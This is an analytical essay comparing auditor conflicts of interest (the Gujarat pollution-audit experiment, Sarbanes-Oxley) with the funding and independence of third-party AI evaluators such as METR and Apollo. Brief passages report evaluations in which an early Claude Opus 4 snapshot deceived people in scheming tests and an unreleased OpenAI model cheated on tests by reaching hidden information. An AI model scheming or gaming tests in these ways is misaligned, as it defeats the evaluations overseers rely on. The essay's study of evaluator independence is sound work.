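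More recent comparisons point towards bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two teams within one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. They also cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

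### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment by Duflo and colleagues, because they randomly assigned plants to different audit systems and then measured the pollution themselves.

Gujarat already had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules were stricter than those for American company auditors, but the regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

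The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the experiment made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
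4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant had complied.

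The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of that cut came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system. Changing the firms' incentives therefore improved their reporting without replacing bad auditors with good ones.

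We can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to the change of payer, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, a lenient auditor would still get more work. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

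Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the accuracy bonus can't explain the whole effect. Their reported readings then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers had not assigned its timing at random. Before the bonus, the plants had assigned auditors, central payment, a higher fee and surprise checks, and nobody can tell how much each of the four contributed to the earlier improvement.

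Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may also not transfer well to other fields. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a fairly clear answer, but nobody can check a company's estimate of its future losses so cheaply. Many Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented readings, which is cruder than the gradual bias that Moore and colleagues describe.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

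The United States responded to Enron, and to the even larger fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors had largely regulated themselves until the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act also made chief executives and finance chiefs personally accountable for their companies' accounts.

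The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to the audit committee of its board, whose members must be independent of management. This is an improvement, because managers usually have the most to hide. But the committee is still part of the company, which still pays the auditor.

Moore and colleagues thought other provisions of the Act were weaker than they looked. The lead partner on an audit must change every five years, but the audit firm can stay for decades. A new partner can reconsider old decisions, but still has reason to avoid losing a client that colleagues have served for years. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to audit clients, but it left out tax advice and allowed the new board to grant exemptions. Moore and colleagues also thought the Act's limits on staff moving between auditors and clients were clearly insufficient.

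Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Regular changes would probably weaken the loyalty that grows over a long relationship. The three-year limit in Gujarat suggests that regular changes alone would not be enough, because a company that must change its auditor can still choose the next one.

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley made bad auditors more likely to be caught and increased the penalty if they were. In the earlier example, this would raise the 5% chance of being caught and add a penalty, but leave the $4 million unchanged.

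### The defence of the client-pays model

Defenders of client-paid auditing say reputation and the law already give auditors strong reasons to be honest. An audit has value only because outsiders trust it, and shareholders can sue an auditor that misled them. DeFond and colleagues' results on going-concern opinions fit this view, and so does the finding that auditors are more conservative with relatively large clients.

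Moore and colleagues reply that these threats are uncertain and distant, while the pressure to please a client is immediate. Congress had also reduced the legal threat in 1995 by generally limiting an accounting firm's liability in a securities fraud case to its own share of the damage. And a threat to the firm may not worry a partner who expects to retire, or to take a job with the client, before anybody discovers a bad audit.

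The better argument for having clients pay their auditors is that a paid auditor knows the client well. In a hypothetical case, an outsider with no ties finds half of a company's errors and reports all of them, while a long-standing auditor finds 80% and reports three-quarters of those. Investors then learn of 50% of the errors from the outsider and 60% from the biased auditor. If the auditor reported only 60% of what it found, they would learn of 48%. Evidence of bias therefore does not by itself prove that another arrangement would inform investors better.

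The 2014 study of issuer-paid ratings is the best evidence for this argument. The argument is less convincing for very long relationships, because the ties that give an auditor its knowledge can also weaken its judgement. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which independence and the quality of audit decisions declined as the relationship lengthened.

Other payers have interests too. An investor who owns a bond would prefer a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply would prefer a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas similarly argues against expecting more accurate ratings merely because borrowers no longer pay for them.

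Reformers also have to consider how many reviewers there are. After Andersen's collapse, only four large accounting firms remained. A multinational company that could not use its current auditor, or any firm that advised it, might have only one or two left to choose from. Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, consider regulation and market structure together for this sort of reason.

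The disagreement is partly about who should have to prove their case. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson, replying to Moore and colleagues, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Nelson's caution was reasonable at the time because the studies of consulting fees conflicted and complying with just one section of Sarbanes-Oxley was expected to cost companies $5.8 billion in 2005. The Gujarat experiment has since shown that changing auditors' incentives can make them report much more honestly, at least where somebody else can check their findings.

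## Whether AI evaluators face the same pressures as auditors

The auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them. Labs still choose nearly all of their outside evaluators, but several take no fee, and all work under far fewer rules than auditors do. The evidence from finance therefore only partly applies to evaluators.

METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early tests of those models. The tests were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. Politicians and labs now expect something much closer to an audit, so evaluators may face the same pressures as auditors without the protections auditors have.

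### Few clients and few rules

A large accounting firm has hundreds or thousands of clients, while an evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen. DeAngelo's argument that an auditor stays honest to protect its income from other clients therefore applies less strongly to evaluators. If six labs each gave an evaluator the same amount of business, hiding one lab's fault would risk its income from only five others. By the earlier example's arithmetic, honesty would pay only if the chance of discovery were above 20%, compared with 1% for a firm with 101 equal clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?"

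A public company that dismisses its auditor must hire another, but an AI lab can usually go without an outside evaluator. NPR reports that no law makes outside evaluation mandatory and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Illinois is at least a partial exception. Its SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". That audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, and the developer still hires the auditor.

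*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that a few developers currently participate voluntarily, and that the small number of specialized evaluators serving them mostly test models and seldom examine whole companies. The paper relies partly on its authors' own experience because little has been published about how these arrangements work.

Evaluators ought to have some bargaining power, since a lab that wants a respected one has few to choose from, but that power is limited as long as labs can go without one. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

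Auditors under pressure can also point to professional standards and say they would lose their licence for ignoring them. AI evaluators have a voluntary standard, AEF-1, and no licence to lose. That may be changing in California, where the governor recently signed two bills that create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes such organizations, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could become dependent on labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

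The threat of lawsuits is weaker too. Someone harmed by an AI model would probably struggle to sue a group that had tested it for a week, especially if the group's report listed what it could not check. This makes it easier for small nonprofits to do the work, but it weakens one of the main reasons auditors have for being careful.

Accenture's position is the closest to a conventional auditor's. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, much as Arthur Andersen did consulting work for Enron while auditing it. Outsiders do not know how much Accenture's other business with Anthropic is worth.

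### Donors, mission and checking

Donors, which auditors don't have, may be AI evaluators' best protection against pressure from labs. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million for 2024. Donors give this money because they trust METR's reports, and many would presumably stop if they learned that it had hidden a finding to please a lab. They therefore discourage biased reporting, as an auditor's other clients do in DeAngelo's argument, and they have far more money at stake with METR than any lab does.

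However, donations are not always independent of the labs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. Even so, Transluce would have had to replace more than a third of its income if these donors had stopped giving.

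Staff at these groups also differ from the typical auditor. Many could earn much more at a lab but took the job because they fear what AI might do, so hiding a danger would defeat their reason for being there. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

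Such motives make deliberate corruption unlikely, but they protect less against the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described, because a sincere evaluator can still give friends the benefit of the doubt. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths professionally with the people under review. A sense of mission may also bias evaluators against labs. Someone who left a lab because it seemed reckless may be too quick to see recklessness in an ambiguous transcript.

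Finally, outsiders can repeat some AI evaluations, as Epoch AI did when it ran its own test of o3. Investors cannot redo an audit, because the client's books are private. But outsiders can test only models they can use, and the result may depend on the test's setup. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. A disagreement between two teams is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a disagreement between two readings from the same chimney.

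The direction of any bias is also harder to predict for AI evaluators than for auditors, because a company always wants a clean audit, while a lab may welcome an alarming report if the alarm is about how capable its model is. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that labs have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their advantage by deciding who gets access and which findings to feature in system cards. He thinks much of the fault lies outside the evaluators, but that the practice makes them look like collaborators.

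If Leicht is right, an evaluator could please a lab by exaggerating a model's hacking ability or by playing down a failure of the lab's security. A donor checking for bias should therefore ask what the report was about. In a review of safeguards or company conduct, an evaluator is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh. In a test of capabilities, the lab could want either a high or a low score, because a high score attracts customers but may also force the lab to add expensive protections.

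### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the best overview of the funding. It traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organizations that did them and to those organizations' funders.

The labs had done 68% of these evaluations themselves, or roughly 353. Outsiders had done the other 166 or so, a little over two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards. In some cases a developer had funded an evaluator of its own models.

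The evaluators' funding was also concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance if funders picked evaluators at random.

Having few funders to turn to can weaken an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that loses one major funder may be unable to find another. It can also narrow the subjects that evaluators study. If four groups depend on the same two foundations, they may all neglect a danger that neither foundation takes seriously, even if no lab has interfered with any of them.

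The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. An analyst who traced FrontierMath's funding in early December 2024 would have found no OpenAI money, because the contract kept it secret. The true number of evaluations with developer funding may therefore be higher than the paper's count. Labs also write their own system cards, so the mapping would miss a critical outside report that a lab chose not to cite. The count also weights a quick multiple-choice test and a month of investigation equally.

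The finding about internal tests seems more important to me than the one about funding. Even if every outside evaluator were perfectly independent, about two-thirds of the evaluations in these documents would still be labs assessing themselves.

### Dependence without payment

METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but it can do little of this work without the labs. Of the 22 assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 19 are partnerships. Without the labs' cooperation, METR could still have tested public models and done general research, but it could not have written most of these reports.

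If a lab withdrew METR's free tokens, METR could use donors' money to buy tokens at the ordinary price, at least for a while. But only the lab can provide its unreleased models, training records and interviews with its engineers. This access matters more than a fee to an evaluator that studies what happens inside companies, and a policy on payments does not secure it.

Anthropic's arrangements show how access can act as a reward, even if the lab does not intend it to. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic was developing in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the top tier also get access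 like an employee's.

METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

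SecureBio therefore has the same reason to be lenient as any newcomer that hopes to publish without approval. This pressure exists even without a fee, though a fee would add to it.

Refusing a lab's money can still reduce the pressure on an evaluator. Suppose two evaluators each publish a report that a lab dislikes, and the lab withdraws access from both and stops any payments. If the first got 40% of its income from the lab, it has to dismiss staff, while the second, which got none, can move its staff to other projects. The second therefore has less to fear from publishing.

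Publicity also gives evaluators some protection. Dario Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator when he called for slower AI development in September, so Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel METR after a harsh report. Few people would notice if Anthropic quietly declined to invite back a little-known group.

### The September 2026 dispute over METR

Amodei's endorsement also drew attention to METR's ties. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) noted that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into reducing AI risk. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, was among METR's critics.

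The most widely read attack was a long post on X by Bass (2026), who claimed to have audited Anthropic's finances and called for a Congressional investigation. He alleged that METR is indirectly "on Anthropic's payroll." Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares through his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass wrote that Good Ventures funds the network of groups that supports METR, so METR cannot risk harming Anthropic. He added that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI, which increases demand for evaluators.

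Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly 5 million views and that Protos had not verified it. Some of the alleged links are real, but others have little or no supporting evidence.

| Allegation | On record | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | METR gets access and free tokens, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their employees | Any payment |
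| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion | Moskovitz confirms that the foundation holds shares. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of a company valued at $965 billion, which would be about $7.7 billion | The actual size of the stake. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| METR depends on this money | METR's public list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works with it | Who all of METR's donors are and how much each gave, since the list is incomplete |
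| The same circle of people runs both sides | Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Joe Benton recently moved from Anthropic to METR | That any of these ties changed a report |

Bass seems to have valued the stake at the top of Forbes's range. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organization, and Moskovitz said he gets "no personal benefit" from them. Neither reply fully answers the point, because a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise in value, whoever holds them.

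Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That amount is small compared with the $71 million METR raised in 2026, and it came before METR became a separate organization.

The donors METR names give a better reason for concern. They include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic's announcement of its first large funding round, in 2021, listed both Tallinn and Eric Schmidt as investors. If they still own shares, METR findings that badly hurt Anthropic would cost them money. Nothing suggests that either has tried to influence a report, and both have given to AI safety for years.

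AI evaluators have personal links to labs similar to those auditors have to clients. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes the Amodei marriage and Benton's move, but notes that the marriage does not mean the Amodeis are funding METR. A new employee from Anthropic knows where to look for problems there, but he may also have friends whose work he would be criticizing, and perhaps shares in the company, so it matters who works on which report.

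METR bans money from labs and their employees, which directly addresses the criticism that it takes their money. It also calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority" and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, says METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". These rules don't obviously cover a donor who merely owns shares in a lab, so they don't address the more reasonable part of the criticism.

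Even if all of Bass's figures were right, his theory couldn't be tested by reading METR's reports. He argues both that METR must protect Anthropic and that it gains from exaggerating the danger of AI, so his theory can explain praise of Anthropic as METR protecting its funders' shares and criticism as METR spreading alarm. A narrower claim, that METR is easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI when the two have done the same thing, could be tested, but Bass did not make that comparison.

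On the available evidence, Anthropic does not pay METR. METR has an apparent conflict of interest through some of its donors and staff, and a larger one through its need for access.

### What evaluators have published about the labs

METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents are a reasonable place to look for favouritism. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey about internal use of its models as evidence on whether AI could automate its research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording and detail of the questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and called this a "significant issue".

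METR's second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence. It keeps METR's objections to the survey and to the gap in the argument. METR published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so anyone who suspects it of softening its findings can see which criticism it dropped and why.

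METR has also criticized OpenAI. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by getting at hidden information. These reports show that an evaluator can depend on labs for access and still embarrass them. They are weaker evidence about the effect of fees, because METR takes none.

The relevant reports are those by evaluators that accept lab money, and the best-known candidate is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4. In early 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model for scheming by putting it in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. The snapshot deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025, said it had since fixed a fault in the snapshot, and released a later version. Apollo acknowledged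 that the snapshot's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

It is unclear whether Anthropic paid for this work. Neither organization seems to have said publicly that it did, and Apollo was then a nonprofit that also had income from donors. The case shows that an evaluator with a commercial interest in good relations with labs can give them very unwelcome advice, but we can't count it as a critical report that the lab paid for.

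The advice was also less damaging to Anthropic than it sounds, because it concerned an unfinished version that Anthropic could replace without cancelling the launch. By publishing the advice next to an account of the fix, Anthropic could present the episode as proof that its testing worked. Advice against releasing the final model would have been a much harder test of both companies.

Epoch AI's low score for o3 is a clearer example because OpenAI had certainly paid Epoch for FrontierMath. By then, however, the controversy over the contract had made it risky for Epoch to stay silent.

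Evidence of softened findings is harder to find than published criticism, because usually only the evaluator and the lab know when a criticism has been dropped. A list of reports that criticize labs will therefore make the field look more independent than it is. The best direct evidence is METR and Redwood's admission that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face attack. Neither had taken a fee for that report, so at least some of the pressure that researchers found in auditing also affects evaluators who are not paid.

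No study appears to have compared the findings of paid and unpaid AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the funding of evaluations but does not test whether it affected their results. The nearest comparison is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. This suggests that companies look less closely at questions they would rather avoid, but the paper compares developers with outsiders, some of whom may have received money from labs.

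Such a study would be difficult but possible. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, but two AI evaluators seldom ask the same question about the same model, and readers often don't know who was paid. For models that the public can use, researchers could instead adapt the method used in Gujarat. They could repeat a random sample of published evaluations, some paid and some unpaid, and check whether the paid ones gave the lab a better result than the repeat test more often than the unpaid ones did. Evaluators would first need to disclose every fee and describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

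## The evaluators' own rules on lab money

Comparing paid with unpaid evaluations would be easier if every evaluator disclosed its fees. Several evaluators have published rules on what they accept from labs and what they disclose, and these rules differ widely. METR takes no money from labs, while Apollo Research asks labs to pay the market price. The rules at Epoch AI, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Transluce fall between these two.

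### Refusing payment

METR refuses fees for its risk assessments, and it also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier labs. The words "at the direction of" rule out gifts that, for example, an Anthropic engineer makes through a donor-advised fund. Many wealthy people give through these funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's wishes.

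METR's *Why donate?* says that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps METR's evaluations trustworthy and lets METR pursue the research it finds most promising. The second benefit gets less attention but may be as important, because a group funded by contracts mostly studies what its clients order. Labs probably would not have ordered METR's best-known research, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete and which forecasters now rely on heavily.

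METR's donors covered the costs of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, so METR did not have to explain why OpenAI, the company under investigation, was paying the investigators. Refusing a fee did not get the researchers everything they needed, however. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

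The rule is expensive. In six months of 2026, METR raised $71 million in commitments, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in 2024, though donors may pay a commitment over several years. Most of the expense is probably staff. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and its website lists 25 technical staff. If each cost $600,000 a year (an invented figure), they alone would cost $15 million, more than METR received in 2024.

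METR could raise this much partly because it was already famous. A new evaluator that refused lab money would have to persuade donors before it had published anything. It is also awkward that METR's donors are paying for work that helps some very rich companies find faults in their own systems.

METR takes some government money. It has a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office and lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. Governments have their own interests in AI, but METR isn't testing their models.

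METR discloses its remaining conflicts of interest in its reports, so outsiders may not learn of a relationship before a report appears. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover lab relationships and funding as well as access to models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but if METR did work for a lab and never published a report on it, donors might never find out.

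AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits. Brundage says that AVERI's donors who currently work at labs are not executives, which suggests that AVERI would refuse an executive's money. No donor provides most of its funding.

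AVERI can refuse lab money more easily than METR can, because it had only about seven staff when it launched. Taking the money would also look inconsistent, because AVERI was founded on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). But AVERI has donors with a commercial interest in AI auditing. One is the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain if insurers began to base prices on audit results, as Brundage hopes they will.

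### Charging the market price

Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to become a functioning industry, modelled on larger and older ones, in which evaluators should get fair pay. Apollo presents this as its policy until the field is ready for other mechanisms. Treating the policy as temporary is wise, since the older industries presumably include auditing, where payment by clients has caused some of the problems that reformers are still trying to fix.

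Apollo limits the resulting conflicts with four rules:

1. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It refuses other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Staff with a financial interest in an organization take no part in evaluating it.
4. It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo's second rule, to refuse donations from any lab it tests, is the most distinctive. Outsiders could in principle compare a fee for a defined job with what other clients pay, but a gift has no market price, so nobody can tell whether it is too generous. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of AI reasoning, does accept donations from AI labs. It requires those donors to agree to its standard testing policy and says the money does not influence its scores.

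But the rule is less clear about pooled money. In November 2025, the month Apollo published these norms, it won its grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI and Anthropic had contributed. Apollo could reasonably say that a pooled fund is not an organization it evaluates, though the rule would have barred it from taking the same money directly from OpenAI.

Two months later Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that had housed it as a project, and became a public benefit corporation. It argued that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required and that a company could grow faster than a nonprofit. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape that market.

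Philanthropists had paid for much of the research that the new company would use, so Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. Without that payment, investors would have benefited from donors' gifts for free. Apollo says it had told foundations it might make this change and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. The nonprofit's remaining funds are supposed to go to its original mission.

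The change brought in two new interests. First, Apollo now has investors, who joined a first funding round led by the firm 50Y. Apollo says they support its mission, but they presumably also hope for a return, and a public quarrel with a major lab could lower the company's value. Second, Apollo has a product that monitors AI coding agents. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, and the labs it evaluates are among the most obvious buyers.

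Apollo's main protection against these interests is the board seat held by Daniel Kokotajlo, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. He is one of three directors, so the other two could outvote him unless the company's rules give him a veto. He could at least object internally, and his resignation would attract attention because he is a well-known critic of OpenAI.

### Between refusal and the market price

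Epoch AI also charges labs and spends any profit on its public research. On this view, a donor should welcome the fees because the labs are helping to pay for research that everyone can use.

Epoch AI has no fixed limit on lab income. Before accepting a partner, it weighs whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish, whether the results will be public, whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, and whether the price is good. A project could do badly on one of these and still go ahead. Epoch says, for example, that some of its advice to governments stays private.

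Epoch's commitment on disclosure is firmer. It promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, both of which its original FrontierMath contract kept secret. Epoch may omit engagements worth less than $30,000 from its public list, a reasonable threshold for a group of its size. The list gives no prices, so a donor can see that OpenAI is a repeat client but not how much money Epoch would lose if OpenAI left.

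FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but caps its combined revenue from them at 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. If every lab stopped paying, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income. The cap also slows growth in its work for labs, because each additional dollar from them requires nine from donors or other clients.

FAR.AI is also unusually frank about its contract terms. It may sign nondisclosure agreements and give the client ownership of the work, so it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. But it will not sign anything that stops it speaking freely about models the public can use, and it says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may delay a report to prevent harm, for example while a vulnerability is unfixed, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

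SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. Charging only the cost removes the profit from repeat business, though losing a client could still affect staff whose salaries depend on the fees. SecureBio states in every public report whether it received funding, which helps readers compare paid and unpaid work.

Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot. But gifts from lab employees made up more than a third of its 2025 revenue, and METR would have refused those gifts. Transluce discloses the percentages, so its donors can judge the risk.

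| Organization | Fee for work on a lab's models | Main limit or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Refuses donations from frontier-lab employees |
| AVERI | None | No donor provides most of its funding |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | Publishes the share of revenue that came from lab employees |
| SecureBio | Costs, or nothing | States in each public report whether it received funding |
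| FAR.AI | Market rate where practical | Caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% |
| Epoch AI | At least consultants' rates | Discloses sponsorship and data access agreements |
| Apollo | Fair market value | Refuses other grants and investments from those it evaluates |

### The AEF-1 standard

Several of these groups have also agreed on common minimum conditions through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* advertised the release of a new standard at the network's public launch. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the standard as *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its current version dates from December 2025. Staff of Transluce, METR, AVERI and SecureBio helped to write it, so the evaluators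 largely set their own rules.

In its account of how it meets AEF-1, SecureBio says it accepts no funding that depends on the results and lets no developer control its research, financially or otherwise. It also says it discloses its funding and any other relevant conflict of interest. AEF-1 evidently does not require evaluators to refuse fees, since SecureBio charges some companies.

Under the standard, SecureBio also chooses its methods and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report in advance and may ask for confidential business information to be removed, but it has no authority to remove a finding for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the change affects the conclusions. It also lists which versions of the model it could use and for how long, and says if this access was not enough.

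These conditions would have prevented some arrangements labs have used, such as OpenAI's right to approve the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report. SecureBio itself now needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio could answer that its principles apply to assessments of models and that this is a review of a document, but a reader who trusts its work because SecureBio follows AEF-1 may not notice the difference.

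AEF-1 is voluntary, but an evaluator can use it in negotiations by telling a lab that the evaluator would have to report any condition that fell short. Transluce plans to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot this way.

Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for full audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, of which he is the lead author, recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between a lab and an auditor in either direction. His coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch, whose policies on fees differ considerably. Not every coauthor endorsed every claim, but their collaboration suggests that they disagree less about disclosure than about payment.

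### Hard cases

METR's ban on payment from labs does not cover the large amount of free tokens they give it. Accepting tokens to test the donor's own model seems fine, since METR would otherwise be paying to test a model the lab wants tested. Tokens for unrelated research are closer to a gift of money.

Suppose an evaluator has an income of $20 million a year, refuses all fees, and gets credits worth $3 million at list price from one lab. It uses $500,000 of them to test the lab's models and the rest for other research. If it would otherwise have bought the computing for that other research at list price, the credits save it $2.5 million, or 12.5% of its income. That would exceed FAR.AI's cap if the cap counted credits, but the cap is on revenue, and a charity might not record credits as revenue.

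A group that refuses fees could deal with this by publishing the value of its credits from each lab and buying its own computing power for unrelated research. AVERI has a partial safeguard because five companies have offered it credits. If one withdrew its offer after a critical paper, AVERI could still do some of its work with another company's models.

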